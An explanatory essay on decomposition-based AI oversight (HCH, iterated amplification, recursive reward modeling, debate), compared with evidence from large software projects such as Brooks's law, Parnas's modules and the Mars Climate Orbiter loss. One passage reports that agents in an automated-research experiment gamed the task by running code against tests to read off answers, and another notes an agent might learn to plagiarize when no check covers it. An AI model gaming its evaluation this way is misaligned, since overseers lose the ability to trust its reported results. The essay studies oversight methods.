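# What large software projects reveal about the limits of factored problem solving

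## What is factored problem solving, and why is it proposed for overseeing AI?

Factored problem solving, or factored cognition, means answering a hard question by splitting it into small self-contained questions, giving each one to a worker who does not need to know about the rest, and combining the answers. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers became interested in it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Someone who cannot judge a long proof or a large program as a whole might still be able to judge it piece by piece, with help. Any scheme that relies on this is a form of *decomposition-based oversight*. Software developers have divided large intellectual tasks among many people since the 1960s, and researchers have measured what goes wrong, so software projects provide some of the best available evidence on the method's limits.

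### A question as a tree

Suppose a school wants to know whether it can take 90 children and 9 adults to a museum for less than $1,500. The worker who gets this question asks other workers two smaller questions, and they ask smaller ones in turn.

- Will the museum trip cost less than $1,500?
  - What is the admission charge for 90 children and 9 adults? *($540)*
    - What is the group price for a child? *($6)*
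    - What is the group price for an adult? *(free)*
  - What does it cost to hire buses for 99 people? *($840)*
    - How many 50-seat buses does it take to carry 99 people? *(2)*
    - What does a 50-seat bus cost for a day? *($420)*

Workers pass their answers upward. The worker with the bus question receives "2" and "$420" and passes up $840. The worker at the top adds $540 and $840, gets $1,380, and answers yes. The worker who divided 99 by 50 saw a line about people and buses but nothing about a museum or a budget, and the worker at the top never saw the bus company's price list.

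Suppose that one of the children uses a wheelchair, and that a bus with a wheelchair space carries 46 people instead of 50. Two buses then carry 96, so the school needs a third, and the trip costs $1,800. The worker who answered "2" answered the question correctly as written, but whoever wrote it had left out the wheelchair, and the worker could not have noticed. The missing fact is an example of *global context*, knowledge of the whole task that somebody needs in order to do or judge a part correctly. The tree could have included another subquestion, "Does anyone on the trip need a special vehicle?", which would have caught the problem, but somebody had to think of asking it.

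### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the nonprofit research organization Ought, uses a thought experiment to explore how much a very large tree of this kind could do. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers at once. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, and each of those has another 100, the tree holds just over a million workers and does about 250,000 hours of thinking. That is more than a century of full-time work for one person, but no one in the tree works for more than 15 minutes.

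The strong form of Ought's Factored Cognition Hypothesis is that people can solve any cognitive task by repeatedly splitting it into self-contained pieces that each take one person about ten minutes. A cognitive task is one whose product is information, such as a proof, an analysis of a dataset or a summary of a story. A piece is self-contained if someone can solve it knowing nothing about the wider task. A person working on one piece of a physics problem would not need to have seen the problem, or even to know that it concerned physics. In ordinary teamwork, people usually know what the wider task is, as an engineer designing brakes knows that they are for a car.

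The hard cases for the hypothesis are tasks that people can normally do only after a long period of learning. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook solves the next exercise with concepts and hunches built up over weeks. Workers who each have only ten minutes can't build these up, so somebody must write them down in a form that a stranger can use in that time, and it is not obvious how. Ought tried a version of the idea by having programmers work on puzzles in relay.

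The hypothesis concerns only what such a tree could achieve. The oversight schemes also need its answers to be trustworthy.

### How the oversight schemes use decomposition

The purest version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH." In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but it precisely defines an otherwise vague idea, the judgment a person would reach with unlimited help from themselves. For HCH to be a good target, a huge team of briefly employed non-experts must be able to match an expert who has studied for years, and the final answer must still reflect the person's own judgment after passing through all the layers of copies. These requirements conflict somewhat, because a person who is cautious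 about which questions to ask and which answers to trust will get less help from the copies.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. Here, H stands for the person and X for the model.

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help.
2. X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
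3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. Training adjusts X so that it produces A when given Q alone.
5. The process starts again with the improved X as H's assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. X learns to copy H's answers to the simplest questions. H can then leave those to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, and the process repeats. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H's choices of subquestions and answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The tree of subquestions only generates training data, and the finished model may well treat a problem as a whole.

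Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after a rule for shuffling 64 items is applied up to 64 times. This problem can be split into smaller ones, since applying the rule 32 times is the same as applying it 16 times and then 16 more. The model learned all five problems nearly as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of H, so the experiments, they wrote, "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks."

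Amplification requires that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. This is a modest requirement in some ways, since ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one are good enough, even if that is wasteful. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their careers or rivalries. Errors are a bigger worry than waste. If a question depends on ten subanswers, each right 99 percent of the time and independent of the others, all ten are right about 90 percent of the time. If each of those depends on ten more, all hundred answers at the bottom are right only about 37 percent of the time. A real tree of subquestions can do better than this by cross-checking, but it needs a source of cross-checks.

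Recursive reward modeling divides up the evaluation of a task but leaves the task itself to one agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a standard method in which a person rates what an AI agent does, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. This method fails when the person cannot rate the outcome, as with machine code or a folded protein. The paper therefore proposes training a series of agents. The person trains the first agent on something they can rate unaided. That agent helps them rate a more capable one, which helps them rate the next. In the paper's example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the person uses those reports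 to rate the novel.

The method works only if evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and if each assistant has a simpler and narrower job than the agent it helps to judge. The list of things to check must also be complete. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, training does not discourage it, and an agent trained to produce better plots may start to plagiarize. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent write the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes at lower levels grow into larger ones at higher levels.

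Debate relies on an opponent to find the piece that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a version in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides who said the most true and useful things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the school's case, the debater who answers "no" can skip the ticket prices and point directly to the wheelchair and the 46 seats. The judge checks those two facts without seeing the rest of the tree.

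Counting primes shows how debate works. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also give a figure for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Without debate, a judge restricted to polynomial time (time that grows manageably with the size of the question) can check answers to problems in the complexity class NP. With perfect play on both sides, debate extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe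 PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines success more exactly for a later variant, *prover-estimator debate*. A protocol succeeds if the answering system is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The judge must also be able to assess the arguments. Irving and colleagues note that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that nobody knows whether it works in general. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow any three in a row but never the whole.

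The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified a handwritten digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when an honest debater and a lying one, who could both see the entire image, took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance. Debate differs from amplification in practice mainly because a superhuman opponent can find the useful subquestion, whereas in amplification a person or a model imitating a person has to come up with it.

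### The limited party is the overseer

In 2018, decomposition seemed useful for two reasons. It could get more work out of weak models, and it could help people supervise strong ones. The first reason is now less urgent, because some agents no longer need a person to divide up their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reached its full potential. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97. Giving each copy a different starting point helped, but the results got much worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

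Someone still has to decide whether to believe the result, and in the same experiment some agents gamed the task. One that was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct instead ran them against tests and read off the answers. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entries, but they had chosen the setting because it had a single objective score. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in such research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and warns of a time when models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A later Anthropic post cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated researchers are dangerous on exactly those tasks that have no objective benchmark and where fallible human judgment would let their errors through.

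The important asymmetry is therefore between the system and its overseer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalizes it as a function that represents what people really want, which an AI can compute easily but people cannot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) accordingly describes amplification and recursive reward modeling as ways of splitting up hard *evaluation* problems. Ought contrasts judging only a system's results with supervising its reasoning step by step, which requires steps that a person can understand.

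These schemes remain mostly untried at the scale they were designed for. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. Debate has a better record. In experiments reviewed by *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a document, but according to *Human-AI Complementarity* it helps little otherwise. This is a problem for overseeing superhuman systems, which would be better than their judges at reasoning as well as having more access to documents.

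The size of the capability gap between overseer and system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight in four games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate worked best at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the system grew stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous AI systems, concludes that it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and step-by-step supervision for agents in actual use. Researchers have nevertheless begun to plan around debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out four claims that a developer would have to defend to argue that a system trained with debate is safe, and it assumes that the stakes of any one mistake are low.

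### Why software is an informative comparison

With so little direct evidence, the inventors of these schemes drew on the example of human organizations. Christiano and colleagues support their key assumption by noting that organizations often far outperform individuals, despite office politics. Leike and colleagues compare their ladder to a company in which each manager evaluates only their own reports. Software projects are organizations of this sort, with unusually good records. A large program has millions of lines, more than anyone can hold in mind, and consists almost entirely of decisions rather than physical materials. Version-control systems record who changed which line and when, and bug trackers record what broke. Test suites provide an *external check* on the assembled product that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. The comparison is imperfect because programmers talk to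 each other and, unlike AI copies, have careers to protect. Researchers disagree about how much human institutions can tell us about these schemes.

Five terms from software engineering recur in this evidence, and a new kitchen illustrates them all. The dishwasher is a *module*, a part that someone can build or replace separately. It has a *dependency* on the water supply, because it stops working if the supply fails and may stop working if a plumber alters the supply. The *interface* between the dishwasher and the rest of the kitchen is everything that each must assume about the other. Some of these assumptions are in the *specification*, the written statement of what a part must do and what others may assume about it, such as the 60-centimeter width of the gap, the hose fitting and the voltage. Others are unwritten, such as the assumption that the open dishwasher door won't block the oven.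 *Integration* is the joining of the separate parts into one working whole, here when the fitter installs the dishwasher and can first check whether its door blocks the oven.

A payroll program that takes exchange rates from another program has the same kind of interface. The documentation gives the format of the request but may omit whether the rate is from this morning or last night. In the school's tree, "50-seat buses" was an interface with a missing assumption, and the parts of the plan were first integrated on the morning when 99 people tried to board two of those buses.

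## How much does dividing work among programmers cost?

If everyone planning the museum trip had talked to everyone else, somebody would probably have mentioned the wheelchair. But conversations take time, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of people. *Coordination overhead* is the time and effort people spend keeping divided work consistent, rather than doing it. The best-known account comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, in the mid-1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and by Brooks's estimate it took 5,000 person-years from 1963 through 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the original estimate.

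### Brooks's law

Managers estimated large software projects in man-months, the work one person does in a month. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that this unit misled them because a project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when the workers do not need to communicate.

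Some tasks, such as picking a field of cotton, divide perfectly, so twice as many people finish in half the time. Other tasks can't be divided at all. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months and can't be shared among several women. Debugging is often like this because its steps have to happen in order. Most programming falls in between, since people can divide the work but have to keep talking about how the parts relate.

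Brooks divides the work of communication into training and coordination. Every new worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so total training time grows in proportion to the number of workers. Coordination grows faster if every part of the task has to be coordinated separately with every other part, because *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two people make one pair, four make six, and 50 make 1,225. Meetings of three or more people add to the work.

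These costs explain why extra people may not rescue a late project. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, they have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only the other two make progress. At the end of that month, five people have one month to do seven person-months of work. Redividing the job from three parts into five also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if the manager had added nobody.

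Training alone does not make the project later in Brooks's example. The original three people would have finished at the end of the fifth month, while five people with seven person-months of work left would finish about halfway through that month. For the larger team to be equally late, redividing and retesting the work must take another three person-months, and Brooks gives no figure for either. He admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated what he named Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He advised setting a new schedule or cutting the task down.

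### A model of the best team size

A simple model shows how the two effects compete. Suppose a job would take one person *W* days, *n* people share it equally, and each person spends *c* days coordinating with each of the *n* − 1 others. The finishing time is then

*T*(*n*) = *W*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1).

With *W* = 400 days and *c* = 1 day per partner, the results are as follows.

| People | Days of work each | Days of coordination each | Finishing time in days | Total person-days |
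|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 490 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 780 |
| 40 | 10 | 39 | 49 | 1,960 |

The fastest team has √(*W*/*c*) people, which is 20 here. Forty people finish no sooner than ten and use four times as much labor. A job four times as big only doubles the best team size. If *c* is zero, as in picking cotton, every extra person shortens the work.

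The model leaves out training and steps that have to wait for other steps, which limit how fast any team can finish. It assumes all workers are equally good, although Brooks cites a study in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. It also keeps *c* fixed. In a theoretical model from *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), each additional colleague creates more work for the others when that colleague directs AI agents, because the others have more output to integrate. The equation compares teams of constant size, so it doesn't cover people who join partway through a project, the subject of Brooks's law. It also counts conversations only as time lost, though a colleague may catch a mistake or suggest a better method.

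### Do larger teams produce less per person?

Two research groups used the public records of open-source projects to study team size and reached opposite conclusions. Each saved set of changes in these records is called a commit.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that larger groups produced *more* per person. They split the history of 164 projects into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each with the number of active people. On average, commits grew as the number of active people to the power 4/3, so a group twice as large made about 2.5 times as many commits.

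They proposed two explanations. One person's change may prompt further changes, for example when someone fixes a bug in new code. Alternatively, a few people may write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case, a larger group produces more per person even though nobody gains anything from cooperating.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found the reverse in 58 large, popular projects. They defined a team as everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days and measured output mainly by how much text each commit changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply by two researchers on the other side of the dispute, gives the main results. Output per active developer was proportional to team size to the power −0.36, so it fell about 22 percent with each doubling of the team. When Scholtes and colleagues counted commits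 instead, it fell about 15 percent. Team size explained little of the variation between observations (8 percent for the amount of text changed). But where productivity fell most steeply as teams grew, the number of colleagues whose changes each developer had to build on also rose more sharply, which fits Brooks's explanation.

Both sides suspected that their results differed because they had studied different projects. Of the 164 projects in the first study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their result held for up to about 30 to 50 people working at once, and that the opposite might hold for larger projects.

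Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With the Sornette method, they found increasing output per person in 55 of the 58 large projects. With the Scholtes method, they found decreasing output per person in 130 of the 159 mostly small projects they could locate. The results therefore depended more on the method than on the projects.

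Gut and Goldman traced part of the disagreement to a questionable choice on each side:

- Sornette and colleagues averaged only over periods in which the link between group size and output was statistically strong, which removed many periods with a weak link. When Gut and Goldman put these back, the number of projects with decreasing output per person rose from 4 to 30.
- Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first days on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. One or two people often begin by uploading code written earlier, which makes a small team look extremely productive. Without the first 330 days, the number of projects with increasing output per person rose from 29 to 76.

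Even with both corrections and the same set of projects, the two methods still gave very different results. The share of projects with increasing output per person differed by 49 percentage points between them, compared with 99 points in the original studies.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) built a sample to avoid several of these problems. They drew 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, from ten bands of team size and discarded the largest and smallest commits. They also merged the accounts of people who used several names, and compared eight measures of output, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. Most of these measures rose and fell together, so which one a study uses explains little of the earlier dispute.

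Gote and colleagues found that doubling a team reduced average output per person by 22 to 30 percent, after controlling for how much people edited each other's code. The doubled team would therefore still produce 40 to 56 percent more in total. The projects show diminishing returns, but they don't show the point in the model where adding a person slows the whole team. Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in productivity. Adding the two measures of how people edited each other's code raised this to nearly half. People who mainly changed code written by others produced much less. Three of the four authors also wrote the 2016 study, so the replication is not fully independent.

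The evidence on small teams is less clear. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output per person rose with team size, though the effect weakened beyond ten people. They also describe an analysis by Lavazza and colleagues of company projects, which mostly found no reliable effect of team size.

The best-supported result is thus that output per person falls in large open-source teams. None of these studies tested what happens when a manager adds people to a late project. The amount of code is also a poor measure of value because, as Maillart and Sornette point out, a tiny edit may fix a serious security flaw.

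### How long does a change take when more people are involved?

Brooks's argument depends more on finishing time than on the volume of code. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured finishing time in two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other had sites in the United States and Ireland. Both tracked their work as modification requests, each for a new feature or a repair. The study measured the time between the first and last changes to the code for each request.

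In the first department, requests took about 5 days on average when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were spread across two or more. In the second, the averages were about 7 and 18 days. In both departments, work that crossed sites took about two and a half times as long.

Distance seemed to slow the work mainly by bringing in more people. Herbsleb and Mockus analyzed 2,227 requests from the first department and found that being spread over several sites had no separate effect once they accounted for the size of the change, how many parts of the program it touched, its severity and the number of people who worked on it. Requests that crossed sites involved more people, and requests with more people took longer. The pattern held when they excluded requests handled by one person, so it was not just a difference between working alone and working with others. They found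 the same result in the second department's 4,974 requests, which they had kept aside as a test.

A survey in the first department suggests why waiting mattered so much. Staff reported about two delays a month waiting for information or a decision from their own site, and about two a month from other sites. Local delays lasted 0.9 days on average, while remote delays lasted 2.4 days. Staff also found it harder to work out whom to contact at another site than at their own.

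The study cannot rule out that unusually difficult requests both took longer and drew in more people, since the size of a change is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Still, it supports the practical rule, which Brooks would have recognized, of dividing work so that one person, or a few people in the same place, can finish each piece.

### Limiting who must talk to whom

Brooks thought that small teams alone would be too slow to build large systems. He imagined ten excellent programmers who each did the work of seven ordinary ones and were another seven times as productive because they needed less communication. They would still have taken ten years to produce OS/360.

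Brooks favored the surgical team, an idea from Harlan Mills. One person, the surgeon, designs the program, writes it and tests it. A copilot knows all the code and criticizes the design. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. The surgeon settles any disagreement. Brooks wanted each program's design to come from one mind, and the arrangement also helps communication.

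A project with 200 people has 19,900 possible pairs. If they are divided into 20 surgical teams of ten, the surgeons form 190 pairs. If the other nine people on each team talk only to their surgeon, that adds 180 links, for a total of 370. Brooks could cite just one small trial of such a team, although it went very well. The study by Murić and colleagues offers some indirect support, because productivity was higher in projects where a few people did most of the work and others contributed occasionally.

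The general remedy is to limit how many partners each person needs. If everyone in the earlier model has five partners, however large the team is, the finishing time becomes *W*/*n* + 5*c*. Forty people then finish in 15 days instead of 49, and adding more people always shortens the job. But this works only if the job can be divided so that five partners are enough.

Fewer communication links do not guarantee less total computation or time, either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) compared AI coding agents organized as a surgical team with an existing system of agents in fixed roles. The surgical team completed more of the work and made a third fewer calls to the model, but it processed four times as much text and took nearly six times as long.

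### What changes in a question tree?

Factored problem solving applies the same remedy as fully as possible. Every worker in a question tree except the one at the top has exactly one asker, so *n* workers have *n* − 1 links, and workers on different branches never talk. The museum tree has seven questions and six links, whereas a team of seven would have 21 possible pairs. In Ought's thought experiment, just over a million workers have just over a million links instead of about 510 billion. Adding a worker late is also simpler, since only the asker has to spend time on the newcomer.

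The earlier model shows how much time this saves. Forty workers can form a tree in which each asker has three subquestions: one worker at the top, then 3, then 9, then 27. Suppose that writing a subquestion and later using its answer together take the asker one day, and that each worker again has ten days of other work. Passing questions down through three levels and answers back up takes nine days. Askers can do their own work while they wait, so the whole tree finishes in 19 days, compared with 49 for forty people who all have to talk to each other. Coordination takes 39 days of the askers' time in total, versus 1,560 person-days for the fully connected team.

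The tree removes the quadratic term because workers coordinate by writing subquestions and combining answers. The saving depends on one day being enough. The training Brooks described is still necessary, because each question has to supply whatever its worker needs to know. An asker with many subquestions also has little time for each. If a worker in Ought's thought experiment uses all 100 helpers within the allotted 15 minutes, they have an average of nine seconds to write each question and use its answer.

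Two workers' pieces can still depend on each other when the workers are forbidden to talk. The wheelchair affects the choice of bus whether or not the worker who counts buses can speak to someone who knows about it. Someone has to tell a shared asker about the wheelchair, and the asker has to mention it in the question about buses. If only a few pieces affect each other, this adds a few lines to a few questions. But if each of 40 pieces depends on all the others, each of the 39 subquestions needs a line about each of the 39 other pieces. That makes 1,521 lines, and the amount of communication again grows quadratically with the number of pieces. An asker can save time by leaving those lines out, but then nobody may discover a conflict until someone puts the answers together.

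## Why do parts built separately fail to fit together?

How much two programmers need to tell each other depends on how the work is divided between them. The model of team size assumed a fixed overhead *c* for each pair of workers, but a good division can lower *c* and a bad one can raise it. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) made the classic argument for this by dividing one small program in two ways.

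### Two ways to divide the same program

The program makes a keyword index from a list of lines, such as book titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to produce all its "circular shifts," then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. "Museum trip costs" also yields "trip costs Museum" and "costs Museum trip," so a reader can find the title under any of its three words.

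The usual way to divide the program is by processing step. One module reads the lines into memory, another works out the shifts, a third alphabetizes them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. To save space, the input module packs four characters into each unit of memory and records where each line starts. The shift module stores each shift as a pair of numbers, for the original line and the place where the shift begins, instead of copying out the text. Programmers working on the later modules must know the exact layout of these tables because their modules read them directly.

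In Parnas's alternative, a line storage module holds the text, and the other modules reach it only through a few functions. A programmer who wants the fourth character of the second word of line 7 calls a function with those three numbers and gets the character, however the module stores it. The shift module offers similar functions for shifts. The alphabetizer has a function that finds, say, the tenth shift in alphabetical order, and nobody using it can tell whether the module sorted the whole list beforehand or did the work on request.

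Parnas then asked which modules programmers would have to rewrite if they changed their minds about five decisions.

| Decision that changes | Division by processing step | Parnas's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters together | Every module | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts | Shift, alphabetizer, output | Shift |
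| Alphabetizing everything in advance | Alphabetizer, output | Alphabetizer |

Under the principle Parnas called *information hiding*, the designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and gives each one to a module that hides it from the others. This also lets teams start work sooner, because they only have to agree on the names of the functions and the kinds of values that go in and out. With the usual division, they must carefully design the tables together, because the tables affect the speed of every module. The two divisions could produce identical running programs, so the savings come entirely from how the designer divided the work.

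Parnas argued from an example rather than an experiment. A good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas said his claim that the second version is easier to understand was a subjective judgment. The second version had worked in a class project, but its approach can make a program slower, because the modules constantly call each other's functions. It also protects only against changes that the designer foresees. If the index had to include Chinese titles, which have no spaces between words, a function that returns "the second word of line 7" would cause trouble in every module that uses it. Parnas found a smaller mistake of this kind in the original design. The specification unnecessarily fixed the order in which the shift module listed the shifts, which ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

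Still, the example shows how much of a project's later work depends on design choices made before anyone writes code. The museum tree follows the steps of a calculation, much like the usual division of the index program. One worker counts buses, another finds the price of a bus, and the asker multiplies. Both workers' questions depend on the choice of vehicle, so switching to a 46-seat bus means rewriting both. The asker could instead have given one worker the passenger list and asked what it would cost to get the group to the museum and back. That would have kept the choice of vehicle inside one piece, but the piece would have been larger and taken the worker longer.

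### How many faults arise at interfaces?

Several researchers have classified the faults in real systems to find out how often they arise between modules. They count a fault as an *interface fault* if it involves something a module uses that lies outside it. In *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (1987), Perry and Evangelist attributed 68 percent of the faults in a large real-time system to interfaces. Basili and Perricone had found 39 percent in a medium-sized system, where interface faults were the largest class.

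*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) studied one release of an AT&T system with over a million lines of code, using questionnaires sent to the programmers who had dealt with each fault. Interface faults made up 49 percent of the design and coding faults but 56 percent of the estimated effort of fixing them, so the average interface fault took about a third more work to fix than the average fault inside a module. These figures are approximate because only about two-thirds of the questionnaires came back, the programmers answered from memory up to nine months later, and Perry and Stieg counted whole categories of fault as either interface faults or faults inside a module.

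The percentages don't show that dividing the work among people caused the faults, because a programmer working alone can also misuse a function they wrote last month. The reported causes are more informative. The most common, at 25 percent, was an incomplete or missing design. Another 18 percent of faults came from what the questionnaire called lack of knowledge, meaning that the programmer was unaware that they needed to know something. Such faults were as common inside modules as between them. By contrast, about 80 percent of the faults caused by missing or incomplete requirements were at interfaces.

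Perry and Stieg also asked programmers what would have prevented each fault. They chose formal interface specifications for only 7 percent of faults, walk-throughs in which developers go over how the parts of the application interact for 25 percent, and an expert or clear documentation for 16 percent. So for about 40 percent of faults, the programmers wanted a better way to learn about the system. Isolated workers can learn about it only from what someone has written down for them.

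*A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2022) summarizes a study of about 700 errors in four commercial products. The study found that two of the four main patterns of error came from misunderstood interfaces, and the other two from misconceptions about what a module or the whole system was supposed to do.

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft examined software errors that testers found during integration and system testing and that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) reports 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Lutz found that they came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings of the software's interface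 with the rest of the system. Many of the programmers had thus correctly built what they thought was wanted.

### Four working parts that did not work together

Mismatches can occur even when every part has already proved itself elsewhere. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, described their attempt to build Aesop, a system for making software design tools, out of four existing parts:

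- OBST, a database for storing objects
- InterViews and Unidraw, a toolkit for graphical interfaces
- SoftBench, a Hewlett-Packard product through which tools notify each other of events
- the Mach interface generator, which writes the code that lets one program call a function in another

The developers expected the project to take six months and one person-year. Getting a first prototype running took two years and nearly five person-years, and the prototype was slow and hard to maintain. They traced these problems to four kinds of conflicting assumptions.

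Several of the packages had their own main loop, the code that waits for the next event and decides what to run. Each package's designers had assumed that theirs would be the only loop in charge.

Parts built separately can assume different data formats. SoftBench's designers expected tools to exchange text, while Mach's expected data in the formats of the C programming language. Aesop's tools used C++ objects. Translating between these formats at every database call became one of Aesop's worst bottlenecks.

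Parts built separately can fail to fit together when their designers make different assumptions about the structure of the whole system. OBST's designers assumed that tools would communicate only with a central database, but Aesop's tools also had to work with each other.

The designers of different packages made incompatible assumptions about the order in which programmers would build and combine the parts.

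Information hiding would not have prevented the conflict over the main loop. A main loop looks like an internal detail that a well-designed module would hide, and it causes a conflict only when a second package has one too. Garlan and colleagues noted that designers seldom document such assumptions and often don't realize they are making them.

Aesop is only one project, but researchers may rarely publish cases like it. Ockerbloom remarked in *Why should reuse be hard?* (2009), on the blog Everybody's Libraries, that the Aesop paper was about a failure, whereas most researchers prefer to write about their successes. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom returned to the subject in 2009 and concluded that mismatch was still an important concern, even though software had changed dramatically. Shared platforms had helped, because developers who build for the same platform start from the same assumptions.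 But more systems were combining parts from many outside suppliers, or changing while they were running.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, because two groups used different units for the same quantity. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software written by the contractor Lockheed Martin calculated the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and saved the result in a file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to work out the trajectory.

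The specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data file required newton-seconds. According to the Mishap Investigation Board's 1999 report, the contractor's programmers used thruster data in English units and did not convert the results, so the file contained pound-force seconds. The navigators assumed that the file followed the specification, and therefore underestimated every firing by a factor of about 4.45, the number of newton-seconds in a pound-force second. They had also assumed that the orbiter would behave like an earlier Mars probe with symmetrical solar panels. The orbiter had a panel on only one side, so sunlight pushed it around more, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter should have passed 226 kilometers above Mars. It passed at about 57 kilometers, and the lowest altitude it could have survived was about 80.

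An end-to-end test of the ground software against the specification should have revealed the wrong unit. The board found no sign that anyone had run one, and concluded that the checks on ground software had been inadequate.

For the first four months, errors in the file's format made it unusable, so the navigators relied on emails from the contractor about the firings. When they began to use the file in April 1999, they saw within about a week that something was wrong with their results. But they raised the matter informally instead of using the project's procedure for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved it. Their measurements were also least sensitive to the effect of the firings, because they tracked the spacecraft mainly by its speed toward or away from Earth, and the firings pushed it mostly sideways.

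### Ariane 5

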